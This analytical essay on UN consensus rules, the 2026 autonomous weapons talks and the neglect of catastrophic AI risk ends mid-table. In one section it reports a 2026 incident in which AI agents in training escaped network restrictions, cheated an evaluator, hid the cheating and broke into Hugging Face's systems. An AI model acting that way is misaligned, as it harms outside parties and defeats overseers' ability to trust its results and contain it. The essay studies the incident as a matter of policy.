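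Secretariats have influence because they write first drafts, and delegates who want something else have to ask for a change. The UNFCCC secretariat prepares the provisional agenda for the climate talks in agreement with the president. Normally only a government or group of governments can sponsor a proposal, but the UNFCCC guide lists exceptions for basic proposals in the secretariat's documents and for proposals from the presiding officer. Secretariat officials who want to keep their members' trust have a reason to leave out anything a powerful state is sure to reject.

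### Proposals that nobody makes

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a professor who decides to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear looking disloyal, expect no one to agree with him, or think that the institution would shelve his idea for good. The minutes would show no conflict. Bachrach and Baratz argued that researchers who study only open disputes miss this kind of power, and they called the process nondecision-making.

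A government may decide not to propose an item because it expects other states to reject it. For example, a foreign ministry could want a treaty on frontier AI but decide not to spend months on a draft because it expects the United States or China to refuse. No state would have blocked anything, and the record would contain no proposal. Consensus makes this more likely because any member could block the proposal. But it can also happen under majority voting, if the ministry expects to lose or thinks winning would change nothing.

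Campaigning organisations, like governments, select which causes to take up. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter used focus groups and interviews with people who work on human security to study how they do this, and found that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups, donors and diplomats are more likely to treat a problem as a serious international issue if a gatekeeper takes it up, and a problem that a gatekeeper turns down often stays obscure, however much harm it does.

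Carpenter found that, besides the merits of a cause, staff considered whether it fitted their organisation's mandate, how it would affect their existing campaigns, what their partners would think, and who was asking. In one of her cases, autonomous weapons, a small group of academics had been warning about the technology for years before Human Rights Watch, one of the best-connected organisations in the field, published a report calling for a ban in November 2012. A coalition launched a public campaign the following spring, and CCW members held their first talks on the weapons in 2014. The order of events fits her argument, though the technology was also advancing and might have drawn attention anyway.

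Catastrophic AI risk has well-known advocates too. Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that he and about 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had just called for international red lines on AI. Such advocates may persuade a government to act, but they cannot put an item on the Assembly's agenda without one. Carpenter's work gives reason to ask which large organisations declined to join such efforts, and why.

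### How to detect a non-decision

The absence of a proposal is weak evidence of a veto, because the record looks the same whether governments feared defeat or had no interest in the subject. Researchers need some evidence that a government wanted to propose the item but held back because it expected others to block it.

Sievers and Daws show that the Security Council held a meeting on human rights in North Korea every year from 2014 to 2017, each time after a procedural vote, and then no more until 2023. According to news reports at the time, the United States planned a meeting for December 2018 but dropped it because it could not find a ninth vote. Reporters knew this because American diplomats had been asking other members for support. The attempt does not appear in the list of votes, so someone reading only that list could conclude that members had lost interest.

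For AI, the best evidence would be similar: a draft that a delegation circulated and then withdrew, a stronger passage in an early text that is missing from later versions, or diplomats' accounts of proposals their governments rejected as hopeless. It would also help to find that a blocking state changed its position and other states proposed a mandate within months, because they had probably been waiting for that change.

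Counting only the states that object openly may understate the opposition to an item. Ebo and Prizeman note that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus. Some governments that appear to be waiting for that delegation to give way may be glad that it doesn't.

Comparing forums tests more directly whether the consensus rule is the main cause. Governments that fear only a single blocking state could take their proposals to the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, but so far they do not appear to have done so. This suggests that the rule is not the main cause, though the evidence is not decisive. Governments may see little point in outvoting the countries where the leading AI companies are based, since an Assembly resolution would not bind those countries.

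## How consensus weakens a text: the autonomous weapons talks

When one of the CCW's 128 members objects to a decision, the others can drop it or keep changing the text until nobody objects. About 100 states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 they settled for a much weaker decision so that Russia and the United States would not object.

### Two simple models

If each of the UN's 193 members decides independently whether to accept a text, and each accepts with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99^193, or about 0.14. So a text that every government is almost certain to accept would fail about six times out of seven. If the probability for each state rises to 0.999, the chance of consensus rises to about 0.82.

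Governments negotiate in groups and follow their allies rather than deciding independently, which makes consensus easier. If the 193 states formed ten blocs, and each bloc accepted as a unit with probability 0.99, the chance of consensus would be about 0.90. A state may also drop its objection if no other state shares it, and negotiators rewrite a text once they know who dislikes it. States also differ in how likely they are to accept. If 191 are certain to agree and two are very reluctant, the outcome depends almost entirely on those two.

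A second model shows how consensus affects a text's content. Proposals lie on a line from 0 (no rules) to 1 (strict rules), and the world is currently at 0. Five states have favourite points at 0.05, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Each state prefers proposals closer to its favourite point and accepts only those it likes at least as well as 0.

The state at 0.4 would accept anything up to 0.8, which is as far from its favourite point as 0 is. By the same reasoning, the state at 0.05 would accept nothing above 0.10, so consensus can't go above 0.10 either, although four of the five states want at least 0.4. Under majority voting, 0.6 beats every alternative, because the states at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 prefer it to anything weaker, and those at 0.05, 0.4 and 0.6 prefer it to anything stricter.

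Winning over more supporters does not strengthen a consensus text unless the most reluctant state also moves. The limit would stay at 0.10 even if the other four states all moved to 1, but it would rise to 0.8 if the most reluctant state left.

The political scientist George Tsebelis worked out the general version in *Veto Players* (2002). Policy can change only if every player with a veto prefers the change to the status quo. Adding another veto player may narrow the range of possible changes but can never widen it. A new player whose views lie between those of the existing players makes no difference, so how far apart the members' views are matters more than how many members there are.

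In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a group should choose. They weighed the harm that a group's decisions can do to members who oppose them against the time and effort of reaching a decision. Requiring unanimity removes that harm, because nobody can be outvoted, but reaching a decision then takes a great deal of time and effort, partly because each member can hold out for a better deal.

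Diplomats routinely trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another, and they agree on vague words that each side can read in its own way. The line model leaves out both practices, and the CCW's members relied heavily on vague words.

### Twelve years of talks

CCW members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, which any member could attend.

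In 2023 member states gave this group a new task, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument (quoted in CCW, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force, and a set of elements is only material for drafting one. The group could therefore complete this task without any state agreeing to write rules.

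The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) kept a running draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). The *Rolling text* states in a note at the top that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. A state could therefore accept a paragraph provisionally and reopen it months later because it disliked a different one. In December 2025, part of the sentence that describes an autonomous weapon was still disputed and in square brackets.

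The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will reported that delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, which set the dates for the next year's sessions. In March 2026 Belgium warned the expert group against a "consensus spree", in which delegations keep deleting paragraphs, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Deleting a disputed paragraph is the quickest way to end the dispute, and it doesn't require anyone to concede.

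By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 CCW members among them. On 4 September, the last day of the group's final session, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia might prevent agreement, but the group adopted its report by consensus that day. At a later preparatory meeting, the chair praised the group for agreeing on a set of elements, according to a United Nations transcript. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) called the report heavily watered down.

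### A dispute about who may speak

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and members had five days to decide what should follow the expert group's work. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The dispute was about observers, as it had been in 2024. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any member complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole observer segment would stop.

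Ireland said this would amount to a veto over what observers say. Germany argued that it would let one delegation take over the powers of the conference president. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty did not act together on everything.

It is hard to know whether Russia also wanted to use up time that members needed for autonomous weapons. It had made the same demand the week before at two smaller CCW meetings, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosives left behind after wars. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda. The earlier demands suggest that silencing the EU was more than a pretext. The conference still lost some of its formal meetings to the dispute, and delegates did much of the later drafting behind closed doors.

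In an article that Løvold quotes, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argued that states have this kind of leverage because CCW members, who once treated consensus as a goal, now require it before doing anything. A state can therefore withhold its agreement until it gets something unrelated that it wants.

### What happened to the wording

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. The CCW already has five protocols, which are separate agreements attached to it, each on a kind of weapon. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

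The proponents argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that choose their own targets. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers the technology, according to the legal news site Jurist. Russia also cited one of its earlier working papers, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Chronicle.lu.

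Løvold gives the fullest account of what happened to the proposal. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. News agencies confirm the outcome, but his report is the main source for the steps on the final night.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The seven states' proposal |
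| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Square brackets around all the main parts |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" | The instrument could also contain non-binding provisions |
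| Later that night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No presumption of a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding force |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No "negotiate" and no "prohibitions and restrictions" |

Some of these changes would have mattered more than they appear to. The 2023 mandate had used the phrase "consider and formulate", so states that preferred it to "negotiate" were asking the experts to continue with much the same task. Codifying the law means writing down rules that already apply, so a protocol that mainly did this would have fitted Russia's position that no new rules were needed.

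The last change may have mattered less. Russia reportedly refused to accept "negotiate", but a mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention in 2024. But the Assembly had specified a convention, while the CCW's members asked for "an instrument" and had already dropped every word that would have made it binding.

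Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. This may have been true, but claiming to lack instructions is also a familiar bargaining tactic, because a diplomat with no authority to concede is hard to push. Løvold writes that delegates in the corridors suspected Russia of using this tactic.

The treaty's supporters were in a weaker position for another reason. The expert group's mandate was due to end with the year, so without a new decision they would have lost the talks altogether. Russia could accept that result more easily. This helps explain why the supporters, although they were the larger side, made nearly all the concessions on the final night.

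### How much the members achieved

The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. This is some progress on the 2023 mandate, since the experts must now draft an instrument rather than just a set of elements, and it is close to a negotiating mandate. But members have not agreed that the result will contain any rules, and each of them will be able to block it.

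Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament and told reporters it showed that multilateral diplomacy could still produce concrete results in a deeply divided world. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry statement that also welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward. According to Jurist, the ministry noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate.

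Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised the agreement to hold more talks but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Negotiators quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) said the agreement was better than nothing.

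The CCW's history gives the optimists some support. In 2002 its members agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosives left behind after wars, without calling it a protocol. A year later they adopted Protocol V, which is binding. But this time Russia has refused to accept even the word "negotiate", and powerful states have more to lose from limits on autonomous weapons than from a duty to help clear old shells.

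The outcome is close to what the line model predicts. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. By the middle of the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The two counts measure slightly different things, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Still, support was apparently growing while the text became weaker.

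The mandate would probably have passed under a two-thirds vote. That would have required 86 of the CCW's 128 members, and the 98 supporting states would have met the threshold even if several were not members. The General Assembly has already passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities. The consensus rule is therefore a good explanation for why the majority did not get its mandate in the CCW, but it does not explain why Russia and the United States opposed it. Those two states might also have stayed out of any treaty that the others negotiated without them.

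Autonomous weapons also differ from catastrophic AI risk as a subject. Armies already want these weapons, and some believe they need them to win wars, so a limit would take away something they value. No government wants to lose control of an AI system, which might make agreement on catastrophic risk easier. But rules on frontier AI could affect a whole industry as well as its military uses, so more states might object. The CCW talks also had a well-organised campaign behind them, and states had made a proposal. The talks show what can happen to a proposal at that stage, but no government appears to have made one on catastrophic AI risk.

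### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus can point out that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW. A treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve little if none of the countries that build them took part, and these states might stop attending if they expected other members to outvote them. The talks would then lose the governments whose behaviour they are meant to change, along with most of the people who understand the weapons.

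The same argument applies to frontier AI, perhaps more strongly, because an agreement among a hundred other states could not directly limit what companies do in the few countries that lead its development.

Defenders also expect better compliance, because a government that has accepted every line of an agreement can't easily complain later that others imposed it, and its officials will already have checked that they can carry it out. But *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) argues that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. An instrument at 0.10 on the line could have a perfect record of compliance and change almost nothing.

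Consensus can protect small states too. In the CCW, an objection from Panama has the same formal effect as one from the United States. Small states often do well when each state has one vote because there are many of them, but a single small country with unusual interests could easily be outvoted. Under consensus, the others at least have to listen to it. But a small state that objects alone may face threats to its aid or trade, which a great power doesn't have to fear, so its veto is weaker in practice than it is formally.

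A new treaty normally binds only the states that join it. This weakens the case for letting any state block the start of negotiations, because a government that disliked the resulting protocol could stay out. Such governments still have reasons to object early, since a treaty can make a weapon disreputable and allies that have joined may refuse to help use it. Even so, blocking negotiations goes much further than staying out, because it prevents other states from writing a rule for themselves.

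Buchanan and Tullock defend unanimity because it protects people from decisions they oppose. The political scientist Douglas Rae raised another objection in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), which is that people may also oppose the status quo, and unanimity does not protect them from that. For example, a country without any AI companies could suffer from a disaster that began in a laboratory abroad. A consensus rule would prevent other states from imposing safety rules on that country, but would also let any one of them block rules that might have protected it.

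### Declaring consensus over an objection

Chairs have occasionally refused to let one state block an agreement. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in December 2010, Bolivia objected to the final agreements because it thought they did far too little to limit warming. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who presided, noted Bolivia's position and declared the agreements adopted. She said consensus did not give one country the right to veto what all the others wanted. Bolivia's chief negotiator, Pablo Solón, protested that she had broken the rules, but the other governments accepted her ruling and the agreements stood.

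In principle Thöni could have tried the same in Geneva, but ruling against Russia and the United States would have been much riskier than ruling against Bolivia. Bolivia was a small country with no allies in the room and little power to disrupt later meetings. Russia had already blocked the conference's agenda that week, and the United States also opposed a binding treaty.

The climate talks had already shown how Russia might respond. At the 2012 conference in Doha, Russia was trying to object when the conference president declared the adoption of an extension to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused to accept the agenda of one of the climate convention's two standing committees unless members discussed how they made decisions. The committee did almost no work during the two-week session.

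## Why rare, extreme risks attract little diplomatic attention

Other governments had proposed a mandate on autonomous weapons, which Russia and the United States were then able to weaken. No government appears to have proposed one on catastrophic AI risk, even in the General Assembly, where a single objector could not have blocked it. This may be partly because officials tend to put other issues ahead of rare, extreme risks when they choose what to work on.

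### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers working on health and transport policy in Washington. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three things usually have to coincide before a government acts. Officials must see a condition as a problem they should address, specialists must have a workable solution ready, and the politics must favour action, perhaps because of an election or a shift in public opinion.

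Kingdon called these three things streams because each mostly develops independently of the others. They meet during short "policy windows", when an advocate with a proposal has a chance to get it adopted. A focusing event, such as a sudden disaster, can open a window by drawing attention to a problem. But Kingdon found that a disaster usually has little effect unless it confirms a worry officials already had. His theory describes one national government, whereas politics at the UN depend heavily on relations between the great powers.

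The UN's work on asteroids fits the theory well. On 15 February 2013, a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured about 1,500 people. A UN subcommittee on outer space was meeting in Vienna that week, and its experts had spent years on a plan to share warnings and prepare missions to deflect asteroids. States endorsed the plan, and the General Assembly welcomed it in December.

An asteroid large enough to cause worldwide damage hits the Earth only about once in 500,000 years, yet the UN's outer space committee, which works by consensus, agreed on a plan for this danger. Astronomers can measure the danger, and the plan was cheap and threatened no country's industry or army. By contrast, a serious plan for frontier AI would burden powerful companies and governments, and before 2026 no such plan was ready for states to adopt.

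### Reasons to work on something else

Most heads of government face an election within five years, and ambassadors usually change posts sooner. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with election results in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved roughly fifteen dollars in later damage. It is probably even harder to get credit for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

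Small delegations have to be selective. The General Assembly adopted 342 resolutions in 2024, so to follow them all, each diplomat in a four-person mission would have had to track about 85, besides other work. Diana Panke's study of Assembly negotiations, *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013), found that countries with fewer diplomatic resources took part less actively, and that many coped by focusing on a few priorities. A country already suffering from drought or debt has good reason to put those first.

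A catastrophe that hasn't happened has no survivors to campaign for action. People who had lost limbs to landmines helped persuade governments to ban the weapons in 1997. People already harmed by AI, for example through fraud or faked images, can campaign too, but for action on those harms rather than on catastrophic risks.

Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that this neglect differs from the tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a little more of a shared resource. When overfishing makes fish scarce, for example, societies can learn from the experience and agree on limits. In a tragedy of the uncommons, people misjudge and mismanage a catastrophe so rare that they have no such experience to learn from.

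Three causes of neglect are central to Wiener's argument:

- People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example, and here they have none.
- Their concern does not rise in proportion to the number of deaths, so 100 million deaths do not feel a hundred times as bad as one million. Wiener calls this mass numbing.
- The threat of punishment deters people less if the disaster would destroy the courts and governments that might punish them.

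Experts worry more than the public about these rare risks, although the reverse is often true after a vivid accident. A diplomat who raises one of these risks may therefore get little support at home.

Wiener thinks the best argument for early precaution is that nobody can learn from trial and error when the first error may leave no chance to correct it. He also warns against precautions that create other catastrophic risks. For example, a pause by careful AI companies could make things worse if reckless ones continued. Disagreement about such side effects gives officials a respectable reason to wait.

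The country that sponsors a proposal does most of the diplomatic work and takes most of the political risk. Suppose a treaty on frontier AI would save an expected 100,000 lives, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people. A country of 10 million would account for about 125 of those lives. Sponsoring the treaty would take up its diplomats' time and might anger the states where the leading companies operate. Every other country would get its share of the benefit without doing any of this, so each has a reason to wait for another to sponsor the treaty.

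Small countries sometimes sponsor proposals that benefit everyone. In 1967 Malta, with about 300,000 people, asked the General Assembly to discuss ownership of the deep seabed, and the debate eventually led to the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. Malta gained prestige, and its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, cared a great deal about the subject.

### A certain million or a 1 percent chance of 100 million

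Imagine that a foreign minister learns of two dangers. A famine will kill one million people this year unless governments help. A new technology has a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million. The expected toll is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, and it is the same for both:

- Famine: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000
- Technology: 0.01 × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000

Diplomats would almost certainly treat a famine as more urgent than a technology with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They would know which countries needed food, and donors could later count the people they had fed. The technology would most likely cause no catastrophe even if ministers did nothing, so critics could easily call any precautions a waste.

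Putting the famine first is defensible if help would do more good there. For example, the same effort might either save half of the famine's victims, or 500,000 people, or lower the technology's risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, which would save an expected 100,000. Waiting is also reasonable if governments will soon know much more and still have time to act.

Doubt about the probability is a weaker excuse for ignoring a risk. If the probability of a disaster that would kill 100 million people is equally likely to be 0.01, 1 or 10 percent, the average is about 3.7 percent and the expected toll is 3.7 million, compared with 1 million at a probability of 1 percent. A 1 percent risk that recurs every year also adds up to a nearly 40 percent chance of at least one disaster over fifty years. And losing 100 million people at once could be worse than a hundred separate disasters of one million,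 because it might destroy the governments and trade that survivors depend on.

*Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without giving any special weight to the distant future. But economists may contribute to the neglect of these risks. In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, a minister said that the usual tools of economics suit small changes and risks that people can price. Economists are less comfortable with improbable, enormous events, especially when the probabilities are uncertain.

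### Is the probability low?

People often call catastrophic AI risk "low-probability". Two studies give some idea of what experts think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) spent months discussing their estimates.

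| Survey | Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
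| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% |

Individuals disagree even more. In September 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25 percent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the chance of human extinction from AI below 0.01 percent, lower than the chance of extinction from an asteroid.

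There are good reasons to distrust all these numbers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the second outcome is one way of reaching the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that wording strongly affects the answers. Most of the researchers contacted didn't reply. Being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a few years. Both surveys are also old by the standards of the field.

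Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that AI extinction estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no accepted theory for calculating a probability. The probability also depends on what governments do, so a forecast is partly a guess about policy.

These objections don't show that the probability is low. Most of the estimates are well above the levels at which governments take precautions, and if the estimates are worthless, the probability is unknown. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is roughly twenty times the chance of a globally damaging asteroid strike over the same period. The UN has a plan for asteroids, so LeCun's comparison doesn't justify neglect either.

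Catastrophic AI risk is better described as poorly measured than as rare. In September 2026 the Scientific Panel wrote that no reliable estimate exists of the likelihood of outcomes such as human extinction. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) quote the passage in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Much of Wiener's argument still applies, because people also lack memories of a new danger, however likely it is. Experiments on uncertain thresholds suggest that uncertainty itself can also discourage cooperation.

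### The Hugging Face incident

Officials got a vivid example of AI agents acting against instructions in 2026. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated between test runs meant to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

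Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI published its account on 21 July. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The breach was serious, but far smaller in scale than mass death or a lasting loss of control.

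Specialists disagreed about what kind of problem the Hugging Face incident was. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* drew mostly familiar security lessons, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw a security problem but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Tucker and colleagues blamed OpenAI, arguing that the agents did what it had built them to do. In their view, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules.

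In Kingdon's terms, officials had seen the same event but did not agree on the problem, and this disagreement affects who should respond. If the problem is careless management, courts and national regulators can deal with it, and the UN has little to add. If current training methods produce agents that no company can reliably control, the case for international rules is stronger.

### What governments and UN officials did next

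American politicians reacted first. On 23 July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general later opened inquiries. These bodies already had the power to investigate an American company without another country's consent.

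The main UN response came in September. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that on the 14th Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI developers about "unprecedented risks". Two days later, Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety". He wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. He warned that the race could otherwise one day end in a "gigantic disaster at global level".

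A reporter asked Guterres whether world leaders should hold an AI summit during their visit to New York the following week. He said there was no time to prepare one properly, though he thought a serious summit made sense "at the right moment", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

On 21 September the Scientific Panel published its first thematic brief, about the incident. Yoshua Bengio said that tendency, ability and opportunity, the three conditions for loss of control, had now come together in a real system.

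In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that the immediate lesson was about basic security failures, and that the graver concern was training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. The Panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

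Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments that dislike the Panel's findings may see this as a reason to discount them.

On the day the brief came out, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On 22 September, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, while Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The Security Council met the next day to discuss the risks of frontier AI.

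### Effects on discussion and on mandates

The incident probably changed what governments discussed. The Security Council might well have held another meeting on AI anyway, but this one concentrated on safety risks. The incident gave speakers a real example to cite, and the Panel had written a detailed brief about it just before the meeting.

However, attention was already growing. On 1 July, two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the Panel warned that AI might cause catastrophic harm, and UN News quoted Guterres telling governments "do not wait". Even without an incident, the General Assembly's annual gathering in September would have produced speeches about AI.

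Another possible cause is that company leaders had already raised the danger, which may make it easier for diplomats to do so. By mid-September Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had also said that development needed to slow, though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from these calls. AsiaOne reported that Guterres was responding to Amodei's proposal when he warned of a race to the bottom.

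These causes are hard to separate because one may have led to another. Kapoor and Narayanan describe several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that had intensified concern about safety, and company leaders made their calls amid that concern. The breach may have influenced the UN partly through these leaders. This would fit Kingdon's argument that a focusing event is most effective when it confirms an existing worry.

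The evidence on mandates is less encouraging. In late November, the General Assembly's economic and financial committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which leaves out military uses, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported that the draft supports the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

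None of these reports mentions a mandate to draft rules on catastrophic AI risk. The states behind the draft outvoted the American and European opposition, but the text covered AI in general. Some Western governments may have opposed it mainly because Russia wrote it, so the vote is a poor guide to what they would accept from another sponsor.

Chernobyl shows how quickly states can act after a disaster draws attention to a risk. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. Almost five months after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, no UN body appears to have started negotiating similar treaties for AI.

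Comparing the Hugging Face breach with Chernobyl is somewhat unfair, because Chernobyl killed people and spread fallout across Europe, whereas the breach caused no known deaths. States in 1986 also had an agency that could host the talks, and its experts had already written guidelines on both subjects. For AI, states have neither an agency with that role nor an agreed draft. The Scientific Panel can't write one under its mandate. In its brief, it reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, and presented their methods as options without recommending any.

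## Development priorities and the competition for agenda space

States negotiated four important texts on civilian AI in the General Assembly in 2024 and 2025. All four are largely about helping poorer countries benefit from the technology, and none warns that AI could cause a catastrophe. No government appears to have proposed rules on catastrophic AI risk. Most of the Assembly's members are developing countries, so their priorities may have left little room for the risk.

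### Four texts on AI

| Text | Who led the talks | Adoption | Capacity and the digital divide | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States, with more than 120 co-sponsors | Without a vote | Help for developing countries to gain access to AI and close digital divides | Accidents and malicious actors, in a long list of risks |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China, with more than 140 co-sponsors | Without a vote | The main subject, including training and technology transfer | General references to safety only |
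| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia | Without a vote, as an annex to the Pact for the Future | Closing digital divides is the first objective | Risk assessments by a scientific panel, without naming a particular danger |
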